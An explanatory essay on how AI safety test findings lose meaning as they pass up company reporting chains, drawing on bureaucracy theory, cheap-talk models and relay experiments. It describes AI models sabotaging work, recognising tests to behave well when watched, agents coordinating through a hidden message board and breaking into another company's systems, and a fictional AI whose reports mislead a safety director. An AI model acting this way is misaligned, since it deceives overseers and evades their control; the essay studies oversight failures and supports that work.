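# How safety findings lose meaning on their way to decision-makers at AI companies

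## From a test result to a launch decision

Safety reporting at an AI company is how the people who test a model inform the people who decide what happens to it. Researchers run tests, called evaluations, to find out what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon or whether it sabotages work that people give it. Executives then decide whether to keep training the model, whether to let staff use it and whether to release it to customers. They rarely run tests themselves, and at a large company they could read only a small fraction of the test output, so they base their decisions on summaries.

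These decisions come at several points in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should need structured safety documentation even to continue a reinforcement learning run, or trial-and-error training, on one of the most advanced models. A finding can therefore matter long before any launch, and it may bear on several decisions with different stakes.

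### The reporting chain

The reporting chain is the sequence of people and documents between those who run a test and those who decide. Companies differ, but the chain at a large one generally has five links. An evaluation team runs the trials, collects raw logs of everything the model wrote and did, and condenses them into a write-up of its methods, results and doubts. A product team, which has a launch date to meet, takes what it needs from the write-up for the launch file, often a summary of a paragraph or two. An internal safety review group reads the file, may question the authors, and settles on a risk rating and a recommendation on whether to launch. Executives make the decision. The board or one of its committees oversees them, usually relying on an even shorter briefing.

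OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one path from test results to a launch decision. Test results go into a Capabilities Report, together with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". A Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and should include notable limitations of its own information. An advisory group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. This arrangement is changing. OpenAI now regards the original framework, largely written in 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

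Elsewhere it is harder to tell who makes the launch decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria and found it generally unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The paper also cautions that written commitments may not match what companies do, so outsiders have only a rough idea of how findings reach decision-makers at most of these companies.

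An AI system can also be a link in the chain between a test result and a decision. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes an invented laboratory in which the strongest internal model, Synth, writes periodic reports for the director of safety research on many lines of work, each with hundreds of experiments. Synth's early reports turn out well, and the director comes to rely on them. He then cuts back a promising safety programme because he wrongly believes it has a fundamental flaw. The scenario is not evidence that this has happened, but the pressure to rely on AI reports is real, since laboratories run far more experiments than people can review directly.

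### Decision-relevant uncertainty

At each step between a test result and a launch decision, someone has to shorten the findings, because a board wouldn't have time to read the test transcripts and do its other work. This becomes a problem when the shorter version leaves out a doubt that the reader needed to know about.

The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the European Union, defines uncertainty in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* as any limitation in available knowledge that affects the range and probability of possible answers to a question. Under this very broad definition, an evaluation of an AI model has dozens of uncertainties, and listing them all would overwhelm the reader. *Fostering trustworthy information* points out that people who use scientific findings already find it difficult to tell uncertainties with consequences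 for policy from those that are mostly academic detail.

Uncertainty about a finding is decision-relevant if knowing about it would change the decision-maker's choice. A report is therefore adequate if its reader would make the same choice after reading all the evidence, including the logs, the full write-up and the messages in which the evaluators argued over a strange result. A single line can be enough, and a 300-page report can still be inadequate if the doubt that matters is in an appendix the reader never reaches.

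A launch decision includes when and how to launch, as well as whether to. A report is also inadequate if it omits evidence that would have led an executive to restrict access or ask for another month of testing first, even if the executive would have launched either way.

Nobody reads everything, so d(E) is partly a guess. A company can approximate it by giving the whole file to a second qualified reader and comparing the two choices. A summary can also pass by luck, because the words "low risk" lead to the right choice whenever the risk happens to be low. Judging a reporting format, rather than a single report, therefore means considering how often it would pass across all the results the team might have obtained. The test also takes the reader's values as given. If an executive would launch whatever the evidence, every report is adequate, even a blank page, and better reporting will not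 change the decision.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argues in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that expert knowledge has little practical value unless its recipients know how sound it is, and that it can do harm if it induces unwarranted confidence. Readers can sometimes make up for a thin report by asking for more information. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had many other times asked for information or data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's nonprofit control, cites this as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to carry out its oversight role. But it is hard for readers to ask about a doubt that the report doesn't mention.

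### An invented example: 200 clean trials

The following case is invented. A company wants a new coding model to work without supervision on the company's own software. An evaluation team gives the model 200 tasks, each with an opportunity for sabotage, such as planting a hidden flaw. The team sees no sabotage.

A model that commits no sabotage in 200 trials may still have a sabotage rate above zero. Suppose the model sabotages each task independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no sabotage in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%; at any higher rate, n trials would include at least one act of sabotage more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 200 trials, the bound is about 3/200, or 1.5%.

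After reading the transcripts, the team suspects that the model recognised 30 of the trials as tests. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being observed, that behaviour is weak evidence of what it does at other times, so the team excludes those 30. That leaves 170 trials and a bound of 3/170, or about 1.8%.

The company needs a rate below 1 in 100,000 because it expects the model to carry out a million tasks a month and believes it could find and repair about ten acts of sabotage in that time. A rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 acts a month. To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000, the team would need 3/0.00001 = 300,000 clean trials. The 200 trials also barely distinguish a model at the permitted rate from one that sabotages a hundred times as often, or one task in a thousand. The first would complete all 200 trials without sabotage 99.8% of the time, and the second would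 do so about 82% of the time, since 0.999^200 is roughly 0.82.

The 30 suspect trials may be the team's most important finding, even though excluding them changes the bound by only about a quarter of a percentage point and both figures exceed the company's limit more than a thousandfold. If the model can recognise tests, it may have recognised some of the other 170 without leaving any sign. If it recognised all of them, the trials provide no bound on its failure rate when it believes it is unobserved, and running 300,000 more of the same sort would not help. An executive who knows only the 1.5% figure might well pay for those extra trials, while one who also knows about the 30 would more likely ask for tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary work, or keep a person supervising it.

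The finding now travels upwards.

| Document | Wording | What its reader can no longer recover |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation write-up | "No sabotage in 200 trials; upper bound 1.5%, or 1.8% without 30 trials that the model may have recognised as tests. Required rate not shown." | The transcripts, and how strong the signs of recognition were |
| Launch file | "No sabotage observed" | The number of trials, the bound, the 30 suspect trials and the gap to the required rate |
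| Safety review | "Low risk" | That the conclusion rests on an absence of observed sabotage |
| Executives' table | A green cell | What the rating refers to, and whose judgement it was |

Nobody in this example lied. "No sabotage observed" is true, but it would be equally true after five trials or five million. "Low risk" is a larger step, because it replaces a claim about what the evaluators saw with one about what the model will do. A short verdict can still be appropriate. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that the word "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, and that once someone has defined that level, assessors can give a plain yes or no. The invented company had set a required rate and chosen to work with a 95% bound. By that standard the correct short answer was "not shown", which would have fit in the table too. The green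 cell also looks the same as the green cells around it, some of which may rest on far better evidence.

Some of OpenAI's rules address cases like this. In 2025 the company dropped the ratings "low" and "medium" from its framework because they had played no operational role, and kept only "High" and "Critical". Where a model performs differently in tests than under real conditions, OpenAI calls for a testing method that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper bound on the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is a sensible way to handle doubt, but it works only if the people who apply the rule know about the doubt, and a reviewer who receives "no sabotage observed" has no reason to think that anything remains to be ruled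 out.

### Five failures that look alike from outside

Suppose the company launches the model and sabotage follows. An outsider sees a green cell and a bad result, but at least five different sequences of events could have led to them.

In the first case, the evaluators wrote down their suspicion about the 30 trials, and a colleague who didn't know it mattered cut it to save space. This is structural loss, in which the division of labour and the reporting rules keep knowledge from the person who needs it, although nobody hides anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "structural secrecy" for this pattern in her work on a space shuttle accident. Something similar happened before OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board through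 which the models communicated. According to OpenAI's technical report, the board's existence and the significance of the messages were still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July.

An evaluator may instead have noticed the signs of recognition and kept quiet, out of fear or because speaking up seemed useless. Employee silence leaves almost no documents, so the evidence for it is mostly testimony. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies after OpenAI had fired all three from its safety staff. They said communications about the firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are parties to a dispute, but they were also in a position to know how those colleagues had reacted.

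Concealment is deliberate, as when a manager deletes the sentence about the 30 trials because keeping it would delay the launch by two weeks. Structural loss produces an identical file, and the file seldom shows whether the omission was deliberate.

In a case of disregard, the finding reaches the decision-maker accurately. The chief executive reads about the 30 trials, understands what they imply and launches anyway. The term covers both reckless launches and those that may be defensible, since OpenAI's framework, for example, expressly gives its leadership the authority to accept residual risk.

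Finally, nobody may have checked whether the model could recognise tests, in which case there was no finding for any reporting format to pass on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar gap in the testing of a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. Limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so the company paused access and built new evaluations.

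The distinction matters because these problems need largely different remedies. A better template may fix structural loss, but it won't help an evaluator who is afraid, and a manager determined to hide a finding can do so in any template.

It also matters for reading the evidence, since each kind of evidence can detect only some of the five. In an experiment where volunteers pass a finding from one to the next, the experimenter has the original and can measure exactly what was lost. But the volunteers have no career or launch to protect, so such experiments isolate structural loss and reveal little about silence or concealment. Theoretical models of hierarchies can show when a self-interested subordinate would slant or withhold a report, but not how often real ones do. Accident inquiries with the power to compel documents and testimony come closest to covering all five, because investigators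 can compare the engineer's memo with the executive's briefing and ask the briefing's author what happened in between. But inquiries examine cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how often the same omission did no harm.

A company's own incident report can be informative about structural loss and about findings nobody made, because the company can admit these without accusing anyone. It is a weaker source on concealment or disregard by the executives its writers report to. Employees' accounts are the main source on silence, and employees often allege disregard as well. Those allegations call for some caution, because an employee usually knows only that they passed a warning on. If someone two steps further up the chain left it out of a summary, the employee would see the same inaction as if an executive had disregarded it. Written safety arguments show whether a doubt was recorded,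 but not whether the decision-maker read it or what the writers chose to leave out.

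## What theory predicts about reports passed up a hierarchy

In the 1950s and 1960s, organisation theorists studied how information changes on its way up a hierarchy, and economists later modelled parts of the question mathematically. Their accounts differ mainly in their assumptions about the people in the chain. Some information is lost even when everyone is honest and competent, because people have to shorten what they pass on. Information is also lost because the writer of a report wants something from its reader.

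### Conclusions in place of evidence

In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) used the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on a conclusion drawn from evidence without the evidence itself. In the invented case of the coding model, the safety reviewers did this when they turned "no sabotage observed" into "low risk".

Every large organisation needs this, and specialists usually draw better conclusions from the transcripts than a chief executive would.

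Someone who reads only a summary cannot check the inference behind it. An executive who sees "low risk" can only decide how far to trust the people who wrote it, which gives them influence. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999), a short compilation of ideas about information and power, cites the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye for the point that when attention is scarce, people who can pick out the valuable signals gain power.

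Absorbed doubts also add up, and no single reader sees the total. Suppose the executives' table has ten green cells, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Every reviewer was justified in feeling fairly sure, but an executive who reads the table as ten facts has about a 40% chance of being wrong about at least one.

### Loss that builds up from level to level

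The economist Gordon Tullock compared a bureaucracy to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. According to Coyne's *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*, Tullock argued in 1965 that distortion grows with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. Tullock also argued that officials have a motive to distort messages, because where there is no profit to measure, the surest way to promotion is to please one's superiors.

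Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out, and that senior officials may end up with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Downs also expected biased officials to favour policies that take too little account of uncertainty, especially under time pressure, which a company with a launch date is likely to face.

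Information loss can accumulate quickly as a report moves up a hierarchy. If each of six levels passes on half of what it receives, 1/64 of the original, or under 2%, reaches the top. The five-link chain from evaluation team to board has four hand-offs. If each hand-off preserves half of the information, about 6% reaches the board. If each preserves nine-tenths, about 66% does.

These figures overstate the harm if people choose well what to cut. A write-up can lose 98% of its words and keep everything that matters to the decision. The list of hypotheses in Downs's 1964 paper, for example, was less than 1% as long as the book manuscript behind it. Downs warned readers that the list left out the explanatory material, so they got the conclusions but had to take the reasoning on trust. The halving calculation applies to decision-relevant content only if people at each level cut that content about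 as readily as everything else.

Downs's theory of bureaucracy can apply to parts of a technology company. He defined a bureau partly by the lack of a market for its output, which excluded General Motors as a whole but could include one of its departments. He counted as a bureaucrat anyone at a large organisation whose own output no market could evaluate and whose pay and promotion depended on how superiors judged their work. Safety evaluators at a large AI company fit that description well.

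These early accounts have less evidence behind them than their influence suggests. Downs proposes hypotheses but does not test them. Coyne applies Tullock's ideas to the American occupation of Iraq, and partly blames the size of the occupation authority for its head's poor understanding of conditions there. But Coyne also describes Pentagon officials who ignored memos from colleagues, which is closer to disregard than to distortion. Filtering can seem to explain almost any bad decision at the top unless someone checks what information reached the decision-maker.

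Downs and Tullock each proposed ways to limit distortion. Downs thought that redundant channels and ways to bypass the middle levels look inefficient but are necessary, because without them leaders at the top cannot tell how much the official channel distorts. Tullock suggested moving decisions down to where the information is and checking subordinates' work at random. Moving a launch decision down to the product team would shorten the chain, but it would also give the decision to the people who have to meet the deadline. Tullock saw this difficulty too, and held that decentralisation works only if the local decision-makers share the organisation's goals.

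A reader can also correct for a known bias. If a team habitually rates risks one grade too low, the executive can read each rating one grade higher. But this correction can't recover omitted facts. An executive can't tell from a "low risk" rating that the model may have recognised 30 trials as tests. A company can make some content hard to distort, for example by requiring every level to copy unchanged the number of trials, the number of suspect trials and the required rate. But an evaluator who notices something the form's designers didn't foresee has to put it in free text, where the next person can cut it.

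### Vagueness as a strategy

Correcting for bias is harder when the writer expects the correction. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The Crawford–Sobel model is the standard model of "cheap talk", meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that the receiver cannot verify.

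Let θ be how safe a model is, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A product lead knows θ, but the executive who decides how widely to release the model does not. Let a be theIT executive's chosen breadth of release, also from 0 to 1. The executive wants a to equal θ and has a loss of (a − θ)². The product lead wants a slightly wider release, a = θ + b, and has a loss of (a − θ − b)². Suppose b = 0.05 and both people know this.

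Exact reports cannot stay honest here. If the executive believed exact figures, a product lead who saw 0.60 would report 0.65 to get the release they wanted. The executive would learn to subtract 0.05, the product lead would report 0.70, and exact figures would lose their meaning. Reports in broad categories can stay honest, because the product lead could exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may lead to a wider release than even they want.

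To find the categories, let their boundaries be θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to 1. An executive who hears only a category chooses its midpoint. A product lead whose finding falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the categories on either side, or else people near the boundary would misreport. The product lead's preferred release, θₙ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

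θₙ + b = ½ [ (θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2 ]

This rearranges to the rule that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching slides from MIT, gives for the uniform case:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

So each category is 4b wider than the one below it, which is 0.2 here. With three categories, the widths are θ₁, θ₁ + 0.2 and θ₁ + 0.4. They must sum to 1, so 3θ₁ + 0.6 = 1 and θ₁ = 2/15. The next boundary is 2/15 + (2/15 + 3/15) = 7/15. Four categories would require 4θ₁ + 1.2 = 1, which makes θ₁ negative, so there can be at most three categories.

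| What the message amounts to | Values of θ it covers | Release the executive chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 0 to 2/15 (0.13) | 0.07 |
| "Doubtful" | 2/15 to 7/15 (0.13 to 0.47) | 0.30 |
| "Safe" | 7/15 to 1 (0.47 to 1) | 0.73 |

In this equilibrium, the product lead never says anything false, and the executive is not misled on average. But "safe" covers more than half of all possible findings, including some in the lower half of the scale. A green cell in a launch table covers a similarly wide range. Bad news stays fairly precise because someone who wants to launch is believable when they say the model is unsafe.

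A safety team known to be more cautious than the executive has the opposite problem. With b = −0.05, the boundaries move to 8/15 and 13/15, and "unsafe" becomes the team's broadest message. The executive then cannot tell a moderate worry from a severe one, even though the team can. This may be one reason warnings from people with a reputation for worrying have so little influence.

Vague reports also hurt the person who sends them. In the three-category equilibrium, the executive's average loss is about 0.016 and the product lead's is about 0.018. If the product lead could commit in advance to reporting θ exactly, their own loss would fall to b², or 0.0025, and the executive's would fall to zero. Wolitzky notes that a sender who can commit to a disclosure policy in advance can achieve more than one who cannot. A product team might therefore benefit from accepting, before anyone runs the tests,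 a rule about which results go into the launch file.

How much information survives depends on the bias. In this uniform case, a bias of 0.01 allows seven categories, while at 0.25 or above the messages carry no information. Even with a small bias, there is always an equilibrium in which the executive ignores every message and the product lead has no reason to write a meaningful one. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium, and later work gives some support for this. A company could still be stuck in a worse one, where nobody reads the launch file because nobody puts anything informative in it. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the central result still holds.

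The assumption that the executive can verify nothing fits AI companies least well, because an executive can ask for the evaluation logs. If a team can withhold results but not fake them, a sceptical executive can treat any missing result as a bad one, which gives a team with decent results a reason to show them. But this works only for evidence the executive knows about. For example, an executive who doesn't know that anyone checked whether the model recognised it was being tested will infer nothing from a report that leaves out the results.

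### When someone stands between writer and reader

A product lead usually reports to the chief executive through other people. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends the model to a chain of people who each want to influence the final decision. When everyone in the chain follows a fixed rule without randomising, intermediaries cannot improve communication, their order makes no difference, and a more biased intermediary can only make communication worse.

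In the three-category example, this means that strategic distortion depends more on the most biased person in the chain than on the chain's length, which is quite different from what the halving arithmetic predicts. An intermediary who hears "unsafe" passes it on faithfully if they prefer a release of 0.07 to one of 0.30. That holds for any upward bias of up to about 0.117, more than twice the product lead's own, and the same limit applies to a downward bias. Ten intermediaries within those limits could pass on the report with no further loss, while one outside them could ruin it.

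An intermediary can even help if they lean the other way and are somewhat unpredictable. Suppose the product lead's bias is 0.3, too large for direct talk to convey anything, and a safety reviewer is slightly more cautious than the executive, with a bias of −0.1. The formulas in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) then give an equilibrium in which the executive learns something about θ. The product lead tells the reviewer whether θ is above or below 0.2. The reviewer always relays bad reports unchanged and downgrades good ones to bad 37.5% of the time. The executive therefore chooses a release of 0.4 after a bad report and 0.6 after a good one.

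The reviewer's downgrades help because they make bad reports less damning. If the executive knew that every bad report meant θ was below 0.2, they would allow almost no release, and the product lead would never admit to a bad result. With the downgrades, many bad reports concern fairly safe models, so the executive responds more mildly and the product lead is willing to be honest. This reduces the executive's average squared error by only about 12%, and it requires the reviewer to randomise at just the right rate. Ambrus and colleagues show, however, that small uncertainty about the reviewer's exact preferences can produce the same pattern without deliberate randomising. I would still be wary of designing a review process around this effect, since a reviewer who downgrades good reports too often or too rarely upsets the balance.

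Their appendix also supports Downs's case for redundant channels. A sender with a bias of 0.1 could convey two categories directly, but an intermediary with a bias of 0.8 would report good news whatever the sender said. If two such intermediaries each hear the sender and report separately, the receiver can still learn what the sender said. The receiver treats any disagreement between them as a sign of the worst possible state. Both intermediaries want to avoid that conclusion, so neither gains by lying alone. They could still gain by lying together, so two reviewers who report to the same product manager may be a poor substitute for two independent ones.

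Companies can also choose who reports to whom. Migrow (2018), in *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, found that a manager making this choice does best by grouping employees with similar biases.

### What a later summary cannot restore

Honest and strategic chains share one mathematical limit, the data-processing inequality. Let X be whether the model is dangerous, Y the evaluation write-up, and Z a summary that someone makes from the write-up alone. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. The inequality is

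I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Once a reader knows Y, Z adds nothing about X, so the pair (Y, Z) has the same information about X as Y alone. The pair cannot have less than Z alone, so Y has at least as much information about X as Z does. Anyone with the write-up could produce the summary themselves and make whatever choice the summary's reader would have made, so the summary's reader cannot do better on average than someone who makes good use of the write-up.

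The two sides are equal when the summary keeps everything in the write-up that bears on X. If 200 trials are independent and have the same chance of sabotage, the transcripts add no information about that chance beyond the count "0 out of 200". But if 30 of the trials may have differed from the rest, the count is no longer enough, and a reader who has only the count can't discover this. A summary that would be adequate if the test worked can easily leave out doubts about whether the test measured the right thing.

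A later author cannot recover the 30 trials by writing more clearly. A reviewer can recover them by phoning the evaluators, because the reviewer is then drawing on a second source and the inequality for the original chain no longer applies. But according to an article at Econlib, an economics website, clearing up a misunderstanding is harder in a bureaucracy, where decision-makers and experts communicate through formal structures.

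The example of the helpful safety reviewer is also consistent with the inequality, because the executive still knows less about θ than the reviewer does. The reviewer's presence changed what the product lead was willing to say in the first message, which the inequality takes as given.

### What silence means at the top

Executives often have to interpret the absence of a warning. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous in a particular way. A test raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Each of four levels of the organisation passes an alarm on with probability 0.8, independently of the other levels and of whether the alarm is true.

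An evaluator who sees no alarm can be fairly confident that the model is safe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is dangerous is (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%. For the reader at the top, the absence of an alarm can also mean that somebody failed to pass one on. An alarm gets through all four levels with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the chance that one reaches the top is 0.9 × 0.41 ≈ 0.37 for a dangerous model and 0.1 × 0.41 ≈ 0.04 for a safe one. If no alarm reaches the top, the chance that the model is dangerous is (0.1 × 0.63) / (0.1 × 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.96), or about 6.8%.

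| Levels the alarm must pass | Chance that a dangerous model's alarm arrives | Chance of danger, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 72% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 58% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 46% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 37% | 6.8% |

An alarm indicates a 50% chance of danger at every level, because the filter drops true and false alarms at the same rate. But the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of safety at the top than at the bottom. If the company launched every model for which no alarm reached the top, it would launch about 63 out of 100 dangerous models, compared with 10 if it used the alarms raised at the bottom.

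The same figures allow a rough comparison of remedies. When no alarm reaches decision-makers, the chance of danger is 6.8%. A second, independent chain of four levels would lower it to 4.7%, and letting alarms skip two of the four levels would lower it to 4.8%, presumably with less effort. A direct line from the evaluators would return it to the original 1.2%.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the levels are independent. If all four would drop the same alarms, say because they share a belief that a certain result is an artefact of the test, then any alarm that passes the first level reaches the top, and the chance of danger when no alarm arrives is 3.3%. Shared habits therefore do less harm within one chain than independent lapses at the same rate, but they do more harm to redundant channels, because a second chain that drops the same alarms as the first adds no protection.

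The fixed rate of 0.8 is probably too high. Half of the alarms in this example are false, and managers who have passed on several false ones may become more selective. If each level's rate fell to 0.6, the chance of danger when no alarm reached the top would be 9.0%, only slightly lower than the estimate with no information. The rate could fall this way without anyone deciding to hide anything, much as in Vaughan's structural secrecy.

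The 6.8% figure also assumes an executive who knows that some alarms are filtered out and allows for it. An executive who took the lack of a reported alarm to mean that none went off would estimate the risk at 1.2%, less than a fifth of the correct figure. Correcting for the filter requires some idea of how many alarms go missing, which an executive can't get from the lack of reports alone. Tullock's random checks could provide it if someone occasionally compared the test logs with what reached the top. Even an executive who estimated the risk correctly would still not know which of the models with no reported alarm had set one off.

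### The case for summaries

Downs's later book gives a reason why executives can't simply read the raw results. As the Nautilus Institute paraphrases it, the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. An executive with five hours a week for safety reading, at two minutes a page, can read 75 two-page summaries or three 50-page write-ups. If 20 teams have something to report, an executive who reads full write-ups has no time for 17 of them. Tullock similarly argued that senior officials could properly process the material that reaches them only with talent "hundreds of times as great" as that of their juniors.

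Filtering can also make alarms more informative. The silence example assumed that managers drop alarms blindly, but some managers have information that the test doesn't capture. Suppose each of the four levels passes on true alarms with probability 0.95 and false ones with probability 0.5. When no alarm reaches the top, the chance of danger is then 2.9%, higher than when the test raises no alarm at the bottom. But when an alarm does reach the top, the chance of danger is 93%, up from 50% at the bottom. Executives also receive fewer than half as many alarms, so they can take each one seriously. Real managers may not filter this well, though, and those who want to launch have a reason to find true alarms unconvincing.

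A warning can be lost in raw data as well as in a summary. Suppose the executive in the coding-model case distrusts the green cell, asks for all 200 transcripts and has time to read five, chosen at random. There is a 44% chance that none of the five is among the 30 in which the model may have recognised a test. Even if one is, the executive may miss a sign that specialists needed some effort to find. The evaluators' write-up, by contrast, mentioned all 30 in a single clause.

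## Experiments on passing findings from one reader to the next

Experimenters can measure how much a report loses at each hand-off, which Tullock and Downs had to guess. They usually use a relay chain, in which the experimenter gives some information to one participant, who passes it to a second, who passes it to a third, and records every version. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method in *Remembering* (1932). His British participants retold a Native American story, which gradually changed to fit what they already knew.

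### Six articles and ten people

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used relay chains to study information about the risks of triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety is in dispute. The first participant in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it from memory with a second participant. The second discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. Five of the 15 chains fell short of ten people because some participants didn't turn up.

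The researchers picked out 61 pieces of information from the conversations and followed each one down its chain. In the chain they describe most fully, the first participant mentioned 30 pieces. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the end, all three distorted. Later participants introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end.

Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions. After that, each remaining piece had about a 20% chance of being lost at each hand-off. Coincidentally, managers dropped alarms at the same rate in the invented example of silence at the top.

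Moussaïd and colleagues found no sign that people dropped trivia and kept what mattered, which would have made some of this loss harmless. Side effects disappeared about as readily as personal anecdotes. But they sorted the information by topic, not by its importance to a decision, and the participants had no decision to make. People who know what a report is for may well be better at choosing what to leave out.

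The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first position, and 87% was missing by the tenth. One chain had come to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding. This mildly supports Downs's idea of redundant channels, because someone who heard the end of two chains would have learned nearly twice as much as someone who heard one.

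### The verdict outlasts the evidence

Two coders also labelled each sentence in the conversations as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, negative statements had fallen to about 24% of their starting number by the tenth position, and positive ones to about 11%. The conversations therefore became shorter and proportionally more negative.

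By then most of the facts were gone, but people still passed on an opinion, and it still influenced the next listener. This is close to what March and Simon meant by uncertainty absorption. A participant near the end of a chain could get the clear impression that triclosan was dangerous without hearing much of the evidence for or against it.

Moussaïd and colleagues describe a listener's change of mind with a simple equation. Let α₀ be how worried the listener was beforehand, from 0 to 1, and let σ be the share of negative statements among the positive and negative ones they heard. Their worry afterwards is

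α₁ = α₀ + s(σ − α₀)

where s is the influence of the message. The researchers estimated s at 0.45, so listeners moved a little under halfway from their earlier view towards the tone of the message. The estimate is rough. Almost nobody had heard of triclosan, so the researchers used participants' worry about chemicals in food and cosmetics as a stand-in for α₀.

Speakers adjusted the message towards their own view. Those who ended up more worried tended to drop positive statements and keep or add negative ones, while less worried speakers tended to do the reverse. The correlation was weak (0.25), and the researchers measured worry after the conversations, so what speakers had just heard may explain part of the correlation.

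Together, these two effects can wipe out a warning even if everyone takes it seriously. Suppose all the readers in a company's reporting chain start out fairly relaxed about a model, at 0.2, and the evaluators' write-up has a tone of 0.8. If each reader moves 45% of the way towards the message they receive, the first ends up at 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.47. If each then writes a summary that matches their new view, the second ends up at 0.32, the third at 0.25 and the fourth at 0.22. After n readers, the remaining distance from their shared starting view is sⁿ times the original distance, where s is the fraction each reader moves. With s = 0.45, the warning has moved the fourth reader only about 4% of the way from 0.2 to 0.8.

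This calculation assumes more distortion than the paper's simulations, in which each speaker changed the number of positive statements and the number of negative statements by only one each. But the simulated messages still drifted towards what the group already believed. When everyone in a chain started with the same strong view, a neutral message eventually came to express that view and no longer changed anyone's mind.

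In the experiment, the message became more alarming as people passed it on, whereas Downs expected senior officials to get too rosy a picture. Both can be true if the direction of the distortion depends on what people in the chain believe and want. The participants started out somewhat worried about chemicals, averaging about 0.65 on the scale, and had nothing to lose by sounding worried. A product team that expects its model to be safe and has a launch date would probably make the message more reassuring, but no one has run the triclosan experiment with such a team.

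Pressure may also affect what people pass on. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* used the same six articles, but its participants had 17 minutes to write a message to someone else instead of talking to them. Acute stress weakened the amplification. Stress in a laboratory is probably not equivalent to the pressure of a product deadline, but the result is a reason not to assume that people under pressure pass on more warnings than usual.

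### Bad news for the listener

Participants in the triclosan chains never had to tell a listener something unwelcome about the listener's own life or work. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser studied that situation in 1970. Their participants learned that another participant should phone home about either good or bad news. Those who knew the news was good were more likely to say so than those who knew it was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

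The messengers hadn't caused the bad news, couldn't be blamed for it, and had no job to protect. People can therefore be reluctant to pass on bad news even without a threatening boss, although one would presumably make them more reluctant.

A safety finding at an AI company resembles the messages in both experiments. It describes a hazard to other people, as the triclosan articles did, and people seem willing to pass on such warnings. It is also bad news for whoever wants to launch the model. An evaluator might talk freely about the model's sabotage risk over lunch with a friend from another company but leave it out of a meeting with the product lead.

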